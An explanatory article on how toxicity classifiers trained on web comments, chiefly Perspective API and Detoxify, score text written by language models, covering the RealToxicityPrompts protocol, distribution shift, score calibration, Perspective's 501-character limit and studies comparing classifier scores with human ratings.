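# How well toxicity classifiers trained on web comments judge text written by language models

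## What are comment-trained toxicity classifiers, and how did they come to score language models?

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely people are to find a piece of text toxic, usually as a number between 0 and 1. News sites and forums run these programs on reader comments so that moderators can look at the worst ones first. The widely used classifiers were trained on online comments labelled by crowd raters. Since 2020, researchers and companies have also applied them to the output of language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers use these scores to compare models and choose training documents, so it matters whether a score means the same thing for generated text as it does for a comment.

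The best known of these classifiers is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Most work on generated text adopted this definition, though critics dispute it. The service covers 18 languages and also scores text for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Most studies of language models use only the general toxicity score.

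### How comments become a classifier

The method for training these classifiers goes back to a project on Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) set out to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on the site's talk pages, where editors talk to each other. They first drew a random sample of 37,611 comments. Fewer than 1% were attacks, too few to train a classifier well, so they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of each block. About 17% of those were attacks, which made attacks far more common in the combined set (11.7%) than in ordinary talk-page comments.

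At least ten crowd workers then judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Workers first had to pass a ten-question test, and the team dropped anyone who scored below 70%.

With ten answers per comment, a classifier can be trained to predict either the majority verdict or the share of raters who said yes. In the second case, a comment with seven yes votes out of ten gets the target 0.7. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy between its output p and the target, which for this comment is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This loss is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. An output of 0.95 gives a larger loss, 0.93, even though most raters saw an attack. A model trained this way predicts how many people would object to a comment rather than how bad the comment is.

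Wulczyn and his co-authors tried both options on several simple models that took counts of short strings of characters or words as input. In their best model, training on shares brought the ranking of comments closer to the raters' ranking (a Spearman correlation, explained below, of 0.68 against 0.59) and slightly improved predictions of the majority verdict. That model performed as well as the pooled judgement of about three crowd workers.

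The classifier was also designed to take only the comment's text as input, without its author or the surrounding conversation. This let anyone test the model by typing in a sentence and use it outside Wikipedia. It also means the classifier accepts text written by a machine.

Two public collections then covered toxicity more broadly. Jigsaw lists one of about 160,000 Wikipedia talk-page comments, labelled by some 5,000 crowd workers, and another of about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. The Civil Comments texts come from independent English-language news sites and date from 2015 to 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report that raters chose between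 "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and that 8% of the 1.8 million comments were labelled toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that most comments had between three and ten raters, though a few had thousands.

### Perspective API and Detoxify

Perspective has changed over the years. The version in use in 2020 was a convolutional neural network trained on a private corpus of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that it had an AUC of 0.97, which means a randomly chosen toxic comment had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

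*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, a single multilingual network that works on raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings, emoji and disguised swearwords. The network first learned to fill in deleted stretches of text, half of it from a general multilingual web crawl and half from about 4.6 billion comments and messages, mostly from online forums. For production, Jigsaw then trained it to predict toxicity on 38 million labelled records, drawn from live traffic to the service and translated into several languages, with English heavily over-represented. So by 2022 the network was trained on plenty of ordinary web prose, but it still learned about toxicity from the kind of text that Perspective's customers sent in.

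Perspective's model runs only on Google's servers. Researchers who want a classifier on their own machines often choose Detoxify, a free package by the company Unitary. Its purpose, in Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, is to predict whether a comment contains toxic language. The package offers three models, each a general-purpose language network that Unitary trained further on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Unitary lists them as follows:

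| Detoxify model | Starting network | Jigsaw competition data |
|---|---|---|
| original | BERT | Toxic Comment Classification (Wikipedia) |
| unbiased | RoBERTa | Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification (Civil Comments) |
| multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa | Multilingual Toxic Comment Classification |

In September 2021 Unitary replaced the "unbiased" model with one trained on both the Wikipedia and the Civil Comments data. Detoxify and Perspective thus have much of their background in common, including how toxicity is defined and labelled. Their agreement on a generated text is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent classifiers would be.

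Researchers disagree about how to read a Perspective score. Gehman and her colleagues treat it as a probability because Jigsaw calibrates the model, mapping raw outputs onto the share of texts that are toxic at each level. A score of 0.7 would then mean a 70% chance that the text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw's 2017 documentation describes calibration against a set that is half toxic and half harmless, a mix that no real collection resembles. Both accounts can be true, but the score would then give the right probability only where about half the texts are toxic. If 0.7 means 70% in such a set, then by Bayes' rule it means only about 17% where 8% of texts are toxic, as in Civil Comments, other things being equal.

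### The RealToxicityPrompts protocol

Comment classifiers became a standard test for language models through *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman and her colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published in 2020. They wanted to know how often a model produces toxic text when someone gives it the beginning of an ordinary sentence. The procedure runs like this:

1. Take sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and score each sentence with Perspective.
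2. Draw 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), 100,000 in all. A plain random sample would contain very few toxic ones.
3. Cut every sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Perspective scores the prompts separately, and those above 0.5 count as toxic prompts: roughly 22,000 of them, against 77,000 non-toxic ones.
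4. Give each prompt to the language model 25 times and let it write up to 20 tokens each time. Each result is a continuation. The model picks tokens at random from among the likelier candidates, so the 25 continuations differ.
5. Score every continuation with Perspective.

Gehman's team summarises the scores with two measures, each reported separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. *Probability of toxicity* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

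Expected maximum toxicity and probability of toxicity both describe the worst that a model produces in 25 attempts at each prompt, which can be quite different from its typical output. Suppose there are only two prompts. On the first, 24 continuations score 0.10 and one scores 0.80. On the second, all 25 score 0.40. The two maxima are 0.80 and 0.40, so expected maximum toxicity is 0.60. One of the two prompts has a continuation above 0.5, so probability of toxicity is 0.50. But only one of the fifty continuations scores above 0.5, and the average score is 0.26.

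In 2020, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a probability of toxicity of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and the much larger GPT-3 had 0.50. On toxic prompts, the two models reached 0.88 and 0.87. These figures measure how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5, so they can be high even when far fewer than half of the continuations do. For example, if every continuation had the same independent 2.6% chance of scoring above 0.5, the probability of toxicity would be 0.48, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48. The 2.6% is an illustration, not an estimate, because real prompts vary a good deal in how risky they are.

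The same paper used the metrics to compare methods of detoxification, meaning any change to a model, its training data or its sampling that is meant to make its output less toxic. Blocking a list of bad words lowered GPT-2's score only from 0.48 to 0.43, while further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.23. From then on, people trying to improve models also used the two metrics as targets.

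The team did not have human raters score the continuations because there were too many. One pass over the prompts yields 2.5 million continuations per model, and the team also scored at least 80 gigabytes of web text to see what the models had learned from. They acknowledged that automatic tools are imperfect and biased, and three of them checked small samples by hand. On 100 web documents, their judgements had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with Perspective's scores (a correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line). On 100 continuations from GPT-2, the correlation was 0.65. The samples are small and the raters were the people running the study, but the lower correlation already suggested a difference between the two kinds of text.

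### How far the practice spread

Jigsaw had not planned for Perspective to be used on language models. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on the tool, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that her team had been thinking about "people talking to each other" when it built Perspective. She called RealToxicityPrompts the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models and named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its users. She also said that developers score their training data and remove some of the text rated as toxic. Vasserman was speaking about her own product, but published research supports her account of both uses.

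Hartmann and colleagues counted that research. They searched three databases of academic papers, went through 397 full texts and, with a dozen additions from citation trails, arrived at 241 papers that use or study Perspective:

| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for other toxicity or hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Measurement in social science | 50 |
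| Filtering of training data for language models | 29 |
| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |

Ninety papers, more than a third, applied a comment classifier somewhere in making or testing language models. The split between categories is less certain than the total. One author assigned the labels by hand, and a language model that repeated the task as a check chose the same category for about 80% of the papers. The count excludes work that used only Detoxify and any unpublished work by companies.

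HELM, a suite that puts many language models through the same tests, later included RealToxicityPrompts and ranked 37 models on toxicity. A multilingual successor to RealToxicityPrompts, PolygloToxicityPrompts, appeared in 2024. Researchers who wanted to compare their results with earlier ones had a reason to use the same classifier, and Hartmann's team thinks this explains Perspective's wide use better than its accuracy does.

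The evidence for 2026 is less direct. The survey's language-model evaluation datasets include one from a 2025 paper on steering a model through its internal activations, so the practice clearly continued after the models of 2020. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues were still able to score 5.9 million texts with Perspective. They wanted to preserve its scores before Jigsaw closes the service at the end of the year, a closure that Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms. They name Detoxify as the most used open alternative, but researchers who switch to it will still be using a classifier trained on the same comments.

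### Measures of agreement

To judge any of these scores, someone has to compare them with human ratings, and studies use different statistics to do it.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same texts agree, here the order by classifier score and the order by the share of raters who call each text toxic. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Because only the order counts, a classifier that scores every text far too high can still reach 1.

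Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters, or a rater and a classifier, agree when sorting texts into categories. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The correction is large when toxic texts are rare. If two raters each call 5% of texts toxic, they would agree on 90.5% of texts by labelling at random, so an observed agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters per text, and the raters can differ from text to text.

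Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with missing ratings and with graded answers such as "not sure". Wulczyn and colleagues chose it because each of their raters had seen a different set of comments, and they got 0.45. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had human raters judge generated continuations and got 0.48. The questions and scales differed, so the two values are only roughly comparable, but the raters of generated text do not seem to have agreed much less than the raters of comments. Raters disagreed often in both studies, which limits how closely any classifier could match them.

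Welbl's team at DeepMind relied heavily on Perspective. They filtered training documents with it and ran the RealToxicityPrompts protocol on the resulting models. Their paper nevertheless cautions that Perspective and similar classifiers were trained on labelled comments from forums and discussions, and that scoring a language model's output falls outside both their training domain and their intended use.

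## What changes when the text comes from a model instead of a commenter?

People train a toxicity classifier on one collection of texts and then use it on another. Statisticians call any difference between the two collections a distribution shift. Let x be a text and y the human verdict on it, with y = 1 for toxic and y = 0 for harmless. Each collection has a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y). Generated text can therefore differ from comments in which texts occur, in what share of them is toxic, and in the verdict people reach on the same text. Each difference needs a different remedy, and some remedies are expensive.

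### Three kinds of distribution shift

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of texts x changes but people's verdict y on any given text stays the same. If p describes comments and p′ describes generated text, then p′(x) ≠ p(x) while p′(y|x) = p(y|x). For example, language models write recipes and product descriptions, which seldom appear under news articles. People would call a given recipe harmless wherever they found it, but a classifier trained on very few recipes may still score it wrongly. The usual fix is to retrain the classifier with each comment's loss multiplied by p′(x)/p(x), so that comments resembling generated text count for more. If the training data contain nothing like a recipe, reweighting can't help, and someone has to label recipes. Researchers can retrain Detoxify, whose models are open, but not Perspective.

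Under *label shift*, the base rate of toxicity changes, but toxic texts still look like the old toxic texts and harmless ones like the old harmless ones: p′(y) ≠ p(y), but p′(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, two language models might write the same sorts of insults, but one ten times as often as the other. By Bayes' rule, the change in base rate multiplies every text's odds of being toxic by the same factor, so that factor is enough to correct the scores without retraining the classifier.

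Under *concept shift*, people judge the same text differently (p′(y|x) ≠ p(y|x)), and no single factor accounts for the change. For example, members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it for their own group without offence. Welbl and colleagues argued in 2021 that generated text should not get this allowance because a language model has no identity, though they accepted that some applications would need a different rule. On their view, the same sentence could be harmless from a commenter and toxic from a model. Judgements also depend on who makes them. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to flag a random social media comment as toxic.

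Re-weighting cannot fix concept shift, because the old labels still reflect the old judgments. If someone collects new labels, recalibration, which maps each score to a new probability, can make the scores right on average. But if two texts both score 0.7 and people have changed their minds about only one of them, recalibration still gives both the same probability. The classifier has to be retrained on new labels to separate them.

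### Differences in form

Generated text usually involves all three shifts at once, and many of the causes are visible in the text. Genre is the most obvious cause. Welbl and colleagues trained their models on C4, a large collection of web pages, and the samples they print include beer tasting notes, an advertisement for music software and a report on a bill in Illinois. Perspective scored some of these samples as highly toxic even though they contain no insult. According to Jigsaw, a score reflects the impact a text may have in a conversation. Tasting notes are not part of a conversation, so a rater has to imagine a discussion before judging whether the notes would make someone leave it.

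Comments have an author, a target and a thread, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scores text without any of them. When a model continues a sentence from the web, the continuation often has no addressee or thread. In a chat, the user's question provides both, and the meaning of the answer can depend on it. "Yes, all of them" is harmless if the user asked whether the plants need water, but toxic if the user asked whether the members of some ethnic group are criminals. A classifier that receives only the answer must give it the same score in both cases.

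Prompts create a similar difficulty. When Gehman and colleagues cut their web sentences in half, the toxicity scores of the two halves were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), from which they inferred that usually only one half is toxic. Scoring the prompt and continuation together would therefore attribute to the model toxicity that a person had written. But a continuation can lose its meaning when scored alone. Welbl and colleagues' instructions to raters include the sentence "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", where the model supplies only "in nice houses". Raters were to call that continuation toxic because it extends the prompt's message. If the sentence ended "in squalor" instead, they were to call the continuation harmless.

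A classifier that scores only the continuation would probably rate both "in nice houses" and "in squalor" as harmless, and so fail to flag the first, which is harmful in context. If it scored the whole sentence, the shared opening might well raise both scores, and the second would be wrongly flagged.

Some prompts also stop at a point where a toxic continuation is likely. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led each of their five unmodified models to write at least one continuation scoring 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". After an opening quotation mark, a model writes another speaker's words, and readers may judge quoted abuse differently from abuse aimed at them.

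### Short and truncated continuations

The RealToxicityPrompts protocol stops each continuation at 20 tokens, or roughly 15 English words. Welbl and colleagues objected that this may be too short for anyone to judge. Because a token can be part of a word, the limit can also cut "assembly" down to "ass", and they warned that such fragments can cause false positives.

They therefore ran the test again with continuations of up to 100 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. The table gives the probability of toxicity for non-toxic prompts in both versions. PPLM, in the last row, steers a model away from toxic text during generation, using a small toxicity classifier attached to the model's internal states.

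| Model (2021) | 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens, whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Trained without documents scoring above 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Trained without documents scoring above 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Trained without documents scoring above 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Standard, steered with PPLM | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Every figure fell, even though a longer text has more room for something toxic. That would make sense if fragments had caused many of the high scores in the short version. A rude phrase may also score lower when harmless sentences surround it. The team changed the length and the ending at the same time, so the table cannot show which mattered more.

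Welbl and colleagues describe the results as similar overall for 20-token and longer text, and most of the comparisons do come out the same way, but one reverses. Steering with PPLM looked slightly better than the mildest filtering of training documents at 20 tokens (0.25 against 0.28), but clearly worse with longer text (0.22 against 0.13). The PPLM results come from 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000, but that is still a large sample, and a gap as wide as the second is unlikely to be chance. The length at which the text is cut off can therefore change which detoxification method appears better.

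Welbl and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores tended to agree more closely with human ratings on longer continuations. They grouped continuations from their standard model by length (under 50 words, 50 to 70, and 70 to 90) and computed the Spearman correlation between Perspective's scores and the average human rating in each group. The correlation was low only for toxic prompts with continuations under 50 words. For non-toxic prompts, it stayed about the same at every length.

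Prompt context could explain this. A short continuation of a toxic prompt depends heavily on the prompt for its meaning, as in the "nice houses" example, while a longer one has enough words to be toxic or harmless by itself. The evidence is thin, however, because only a quarter of the 300 texts the team rated per model came from toxic prompts, and those 75 were divided among three length groups. The original 20-token continuations would all fall near the bottom of the shortest group, so the agreement at that length is unknown.

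In a small check by hand, Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective more closely on web documents than on continuations from GPT-2. Length may also explain some of this gap, regardless of who wrote the texts, because the web documents were whole pages and the continuations were short.

### The 501-character limit

Very long texts have the opposite problem. *Hacker's Paradise* (Talas and Hutchings, 2023) used Perspective to score song lyrics posted on a cybercrime forum. Some plainly insulting posts received surprisingly low scores, and the researchers found that Perspective used only the first 501 characters of a text.

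A user would have had trouble noticing the limit. The service accepted requests of up to 20 kilobytes without an error, and its response marked the score as covering the full text. Jigsaw did say on its website that the model suited texts about as long as the comments it was trained on. Talas and Hutchings found no public mention of the limit and reported it to the Perspective team as a bug. Hartmann and colleagues repeat the finding in 2026 and add that the published documentation omits the limit. The test came after Jigsaw replaced Perspective's model in 2022, so it does not show whether the version that scored text from GPT-2 and GPT-3 had the same limit.

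The limit hardly matters for RealToxicityPrompts, since its 20-token continuations are under 100 characters. Even continuations of 100 tokens mostly fit, but chat answers do not. English takes about six characters per word, including the space, so a 400-word answer has about 2,400 characters. Perspective would score the first 84 words or so and ignore the remaining 79%. For a 1,000-word answer, it would ignore about 92%. If a 400-word answer contained one toxic sentence at a random place, the classifier would miss it about four times in five.

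Researchers can split a long answer into pieces, score each piece and keep the highest score. This covers the whole answer, but each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. A 2,400-character answer makes five pieces. If each harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole answer would have a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Long answers would look more toxic than short ones even if people found both equally harmless.

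### Correcting a score for the base rate

Label shift has an exact correction. Let s be a classifier's score and π the share of toxic texts in the collection for which the score gives the right probability. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

odds(toxic | s) = [p(s | toxic) / p(s | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor measures how much more often toxic texts get this score than harmless ones do. Under label shift it stays the same, because toxic texts still score like toxic texts and harmless ones like harmless ones. Only the second factor, the prior odds, changes. If the new collection has a toxic share of π′, dividing the new equation by the old one gives

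new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% probability of toxicity in a collection where half the texts are toxic. The odds for that score are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the prior odds are 1. In a new collection where 2% of texts are toxic, the prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The new odds for the same score are 4 × 0.0204 = 0.082, so the probability is 0.082/1.082, or about 7.5%. The next table gives the results for other scores.

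| Score, right when half the texts are toxic | Probability when 8% are toxic | Probability when 2% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 28% |
| 0.98 | 81% | 50% |

With a base rate of 2%, a text has to score 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic. At a score of 0.5, where RealToxicityPrompts starts counting a continuation as toxic, the chance would still be 2%, the same as for a text drawn at random.

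Base rates this low occur in generated text. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and had people rate the continuations from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). After correcting for having oversampled high-scoring texts, they found an average of about 0.10 for their standard model and between 0.02 and 0.04 for a model trained on heavily filtered documents. Each average is rough because it rests on only 100 texts, but the results show that the base rate depends on the model. It also depends on the prompts, since toxic prompts lead to more toxic text. Comparing several models may therefore require a separate correction for each one.

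### What does a Perspective score mean?

To use the formula, you have to know which collection of texts Perspective's scores are right for, and researchers disagree about that. Gehman's team and Welbl and colleagues both read a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Welbl and colleagues point out that a text scoring 0.7 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not necessarily worse.

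Hartmann and colleagues say that Jigsaw normalises the scores to a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. They argue that a score doesn't correspond to the prevalence or severity of toxicity, or to how much raters agree. VentureBeat, reporting on Jigsaw's release of the Civil Comments labels, interpreted such scores as the share of raters who object.

The share of raters who call a text toxic is easily confused with the probability that a majority of them will. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of calling a text toxic, a majority will do so 84% of the time. A score can therefore match the share of raters and still look wrong in a study that uses majority votes.

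Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested Perspective's scores on 1,000 tweets. They drew these from 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British general election, taking 50 from each 0.05 step of Perspective's range. Five trained annotators judged every tweet by Perspective's definition of toxicity, and the majority judgment became the tweet's label. Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.90, but only about 20% of the tweets that scored about 0.7 were toxic, far below both 70% and 84%.

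The team also computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless). On tweets held back for checking, Perspective's raw scores got 0.25, the same as predicting 0.5 for every tweet. After the team used the other tweets to fit a new curve from scores to probabilities, the Brier score fell to 0.06. Part of that improvement was easy to get because few of the tweets were toxic, so even predicting the same low probability for every tweet would have done fairly well.

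These results are evidence against reading the raw score as a probability outside the collection used to calibrate it. They do not quite fit Hartmann's account either. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in a half-toxic set, the odds formula would convert it to 20% at a base rate of about 10%. But the true base rate must have been much lower. No annotator called more than 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, even though the sample was full of high scores, which were rare among the tweets candidates received. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received 3,700 tweets, of which ten scored above 0.7. At a base rate of 1%, the formula would predict about 2%, far below the 20% that the annotators found. So either Jigsaw's normalisation works differently or toxic tweets do not score like the toxic comments in Jigsaw's set. In both cases, correcting for the base rate alone would have made the estimates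 too low.

The normalisation may have a more modest purpose than the debate assumes. Vidgen and colleagues understood it mainly as a way to keep 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderators each time Jigsaw updated the model, though Jigsaw had not published the full method. That would not guarantee stable scores on other kinds of text, and scores on RealToxicityPrompts did change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored its prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The prompts are half-sentences from web pages, and calibrating on whole comments does not constrain their scores.

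Scores also depend on the language of the text. Nogara (2023) compared scores across languages for tweets and randomly chosen Wikipedia summaries, and found them consistently higher in German than in any other language, whatever the content. Random Wikipedia summaries are unlikely to be ruder in German, so the same score cannot mean the same probability of toxicity in every language.

Anyone who needs probabilities for generated text can avoid the dispute by following Vidgen and colleagues' recommendation to sample texts evenly across the score range from the collection in question, have people label them, and fit a new curve. In their study, precision was improving more slowly by the time they had about 1,000 labels. The labels reflect current judgments of current model output, so the new curve accounts for all three kinds of shift on average. It will hold only for that model and that kind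 of prompt. The curve never falls, so a harmless tasting note that scored above a veiled insult before recalibration will not score below it afterwards.

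## How closely do classifier scores match human ratings of generated text?

Checking a classifier on generated text requires people to rate the same texts, which takes time and money, so the samples are small. Gehman's team rated 100 continuations from GPT-2, and Welbl and colleagues hired annotators to rate 300 from their own model. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, rated 950 sentences from exchanges with chatbots. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, rated 100 replies from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The table gives the results for models without any detoxification.

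| Study | Texts | Raters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues (2020) | 100 continuations from GPT-2 | Three of the authors | Pearson correlation with Perspective | 0.65 |
| Welbl and colleagues (2021) | 300 continuations from a model with 1.4 billion parameters | At least three hired annotators per text | Spearman correlation | Perspective 0.49, BERT classifier 0.59 |
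| Si and colleagues (2022) | 950 chatbot replies and queries | Majority vote of three authors | Precision and recall of Perspective at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.53 and 0.64 |
| Howard and colleagues (2024) | 50 replies listing five keywords | Three of the authors | Fleiss' kappa with Perspective as a fourth rater, threshold 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Howard and colleagues (2024) | 50 replies that mention a Black person | Three of the authors | Fleiss' kappa with Perspective as a fourth rater | 0.72 |

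Perspective's kappa of 0.88 on the keyword lists can't be compared directly with its correlation of 0.49 on Welbl's continuations, because they are different measures. Each figure also depends on how the researchers chose their texts.

### Agreement on individual texts

Welbl and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies. Their 49 annotators chose from four labels much like those used by the Civil Comments raters. The team dropped the "Not Sure" answers and averaged the rest, counting "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" as 1 and "Not Toxic" as 0.

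The classifier that reached 0.59 was a BERT network that the team had trained for one pass through Civil Comments. It classified 96.8% of held-out comments correctly, but only about 8% of Civil Comments are toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would get about 92%. It still did better than Perspective on the generated text, so learning from comments doesn't alone explain Perspective's weak result. With only 300 texts, though, the gap of 0.10 is weak evidence at best.

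Even a perfect classifier could not have reached a correlation of 1, so 0.49 is better than it sounds. Human ratings take only a few values, so many texts tie, while classifier scores rarely tie. If raters always agreed on whether a text was toxic or harmless, and a classifier scored every toxic text above every harmless one, it would still rank the harmless texts among themselves, although their human ratings were all tied. With p as the share of toxic texts, the Spearman correlation would be √(3p(1 − p)). That is 0.87 when half the texts are toxic, 0.69 at 20%, 0.52 at 10% and 0.24 at 2%.

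The formula only roughly fits Welbl's sample, because the annotators sometimes disagreed, so some average ratings fell between 0 and 1. But if a fifth of the texts were toxic, a correlation of 0.49 would be about 70% of the highest possible value. Ties also complicate the comparison with Wikipedia comments, where Wulczyn's best model reached a correlation of 0.68. About ten people rated each of those comments, so the averages could take many more values and there were fewer ties. Some of the drop from 0.68 to 0.49 may therefore come from the number of raters rather than the text.

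The team also divided the continuations by Perspective score and computed the correlation within each quarter of the scale.

| Prompts | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Non-toxic | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.11 |

Correlations shrink when the range of scores is narrow, and some of these groups must be very small, so the slightly negative values are probably no different from zero. Even so, the results for non-toxic prompts suggest that Perspective could distinguish low-scoring continuations from high-scoring ones but could not rank the high-scoring ones. A continuation that scored 0.95 was no more likely to offend people than one that scored 0.80.

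That is a problem for anyone who takes the scores literally. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that judges completions with Perspective, interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 human moderators would consider the text toxic. Under that interpretation, more people should object to a text scored 0.95 than to one scored 0.80. Jigsaw replaced Perspective's network after Welbl's study. The newer version may rank high-scoring text better, but users would need new human ratings to check.

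Si and colleagues tested whether people agree with Perspective when it calls a sentence toxic. Their sample combined replies from five chatbots, including three sizes of BlenderBot, with the queries that prompted them. Some of the queries were posts people had written on 4chan and Reddit, so the sample is not purely machine-written. Of the sentences Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher, 53% were toxic by majority vote (precision), and it flagged 64% of all the toxic sentences (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.58. Perspective wrongly flagged a sentence telling someone that they looked silly, and it missed a claim not to know a single successful Black person.

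The study doesn't give the share of toxic sentences, but its other figures imply that it was between 8% and 11%. Perspective would then have flagged between 5% and 7% of the non-toxic sentences, and its Cohen's kappa with the majority vote would be about 0.53. The three human raters had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, so Perspective seems to have agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors Perspective, because a majority vote is less noisy than one rater's judgment and therefore easier to agree with.

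Si's team ran a second toxicity classifier, ToxicBert, on the same sentences. It had a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.65, and it labeled 96% of the sentences the same way Perspective did. Because their labels differed so rarely, the two classifiers must have had most of their false positives in common. A researcher who used ToxicBert to check Perspective would have found that the scores were consistent, even though about half the flagged sentences were harmless.

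Howard and colleagues found much closer agreement. They asked models for five keywords describing the personality of someone in a picture. Three of the authors labelled 50 answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.879. When they added Perspective as a fourth rater, kappa was still 0.879, so Perspective agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

However, lists of keywords are easy to classify because they contain no sarcasm or quotation to misread, and an insulting word usually stands out. The team also reported that its threshold of 0.3 worked well on the same 50 answers, without testing it on new ones. If they tried other thresholds first, part of the agreement comes from picking the best one.

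Counting a classifier as a fourth rater can also hide much disagreement. Four raters form six pairs, three of which are all human. For the 50 replies that mention a Black person, the humans alone had a kappa of 0.86, and adding Perspective lowered it to 0.72. If the four-rater kappa is roughly the average over all six pairs, the three pairs with Perspective had a kappa of about 0.58, since (0.86 + 0.58)/2 = 0.72. Howard's team describes the agreement on these replies as "slightly lower", but by this estimate it fell from 0.88 to 0.58. Neither figure is precise, because each set has only 50 texts.

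### How sampling and thresholds change the figures

The choice of texts can raise or lower these statistics even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Consider a classifier that flags 80% of toxic texts and 6% of harmless ones. If half the texts in a sample are toxic, its Cohen's kappa with human raters is 0.74. Kappa falls to 0.64 if 10% are toxic, and to 0.46 if 4% are.

Howard and colleagues rated 50 keyword lists, chosen evenly from five score ranges, so 60% of the lists scored above 0.4. But when the team showed real photographs to five open models and asked for keywords about the person's characteristics, at least 90% of the answers scored 0.25 or lower, whatever the person's race and gender. Toxic answers were probably much rarer in this ordinary output than among the 50 rated lists. If so, the same classifier would have a lower kappa on it.

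Random samples represent ordinary output, but they may contain hardly any toxic text. *BOLD* (2021), a test of bias in generated text, checked its toxicity measure on 152 randomly chosen texts about men and women, taken from Wikipedia and several language models. Crowd workers labelled each text as toxic or neutral. If 2% of such texts were toxic, a sample of this size would contain about three toxic ones, too few to estimate a classifier's recall precisely.

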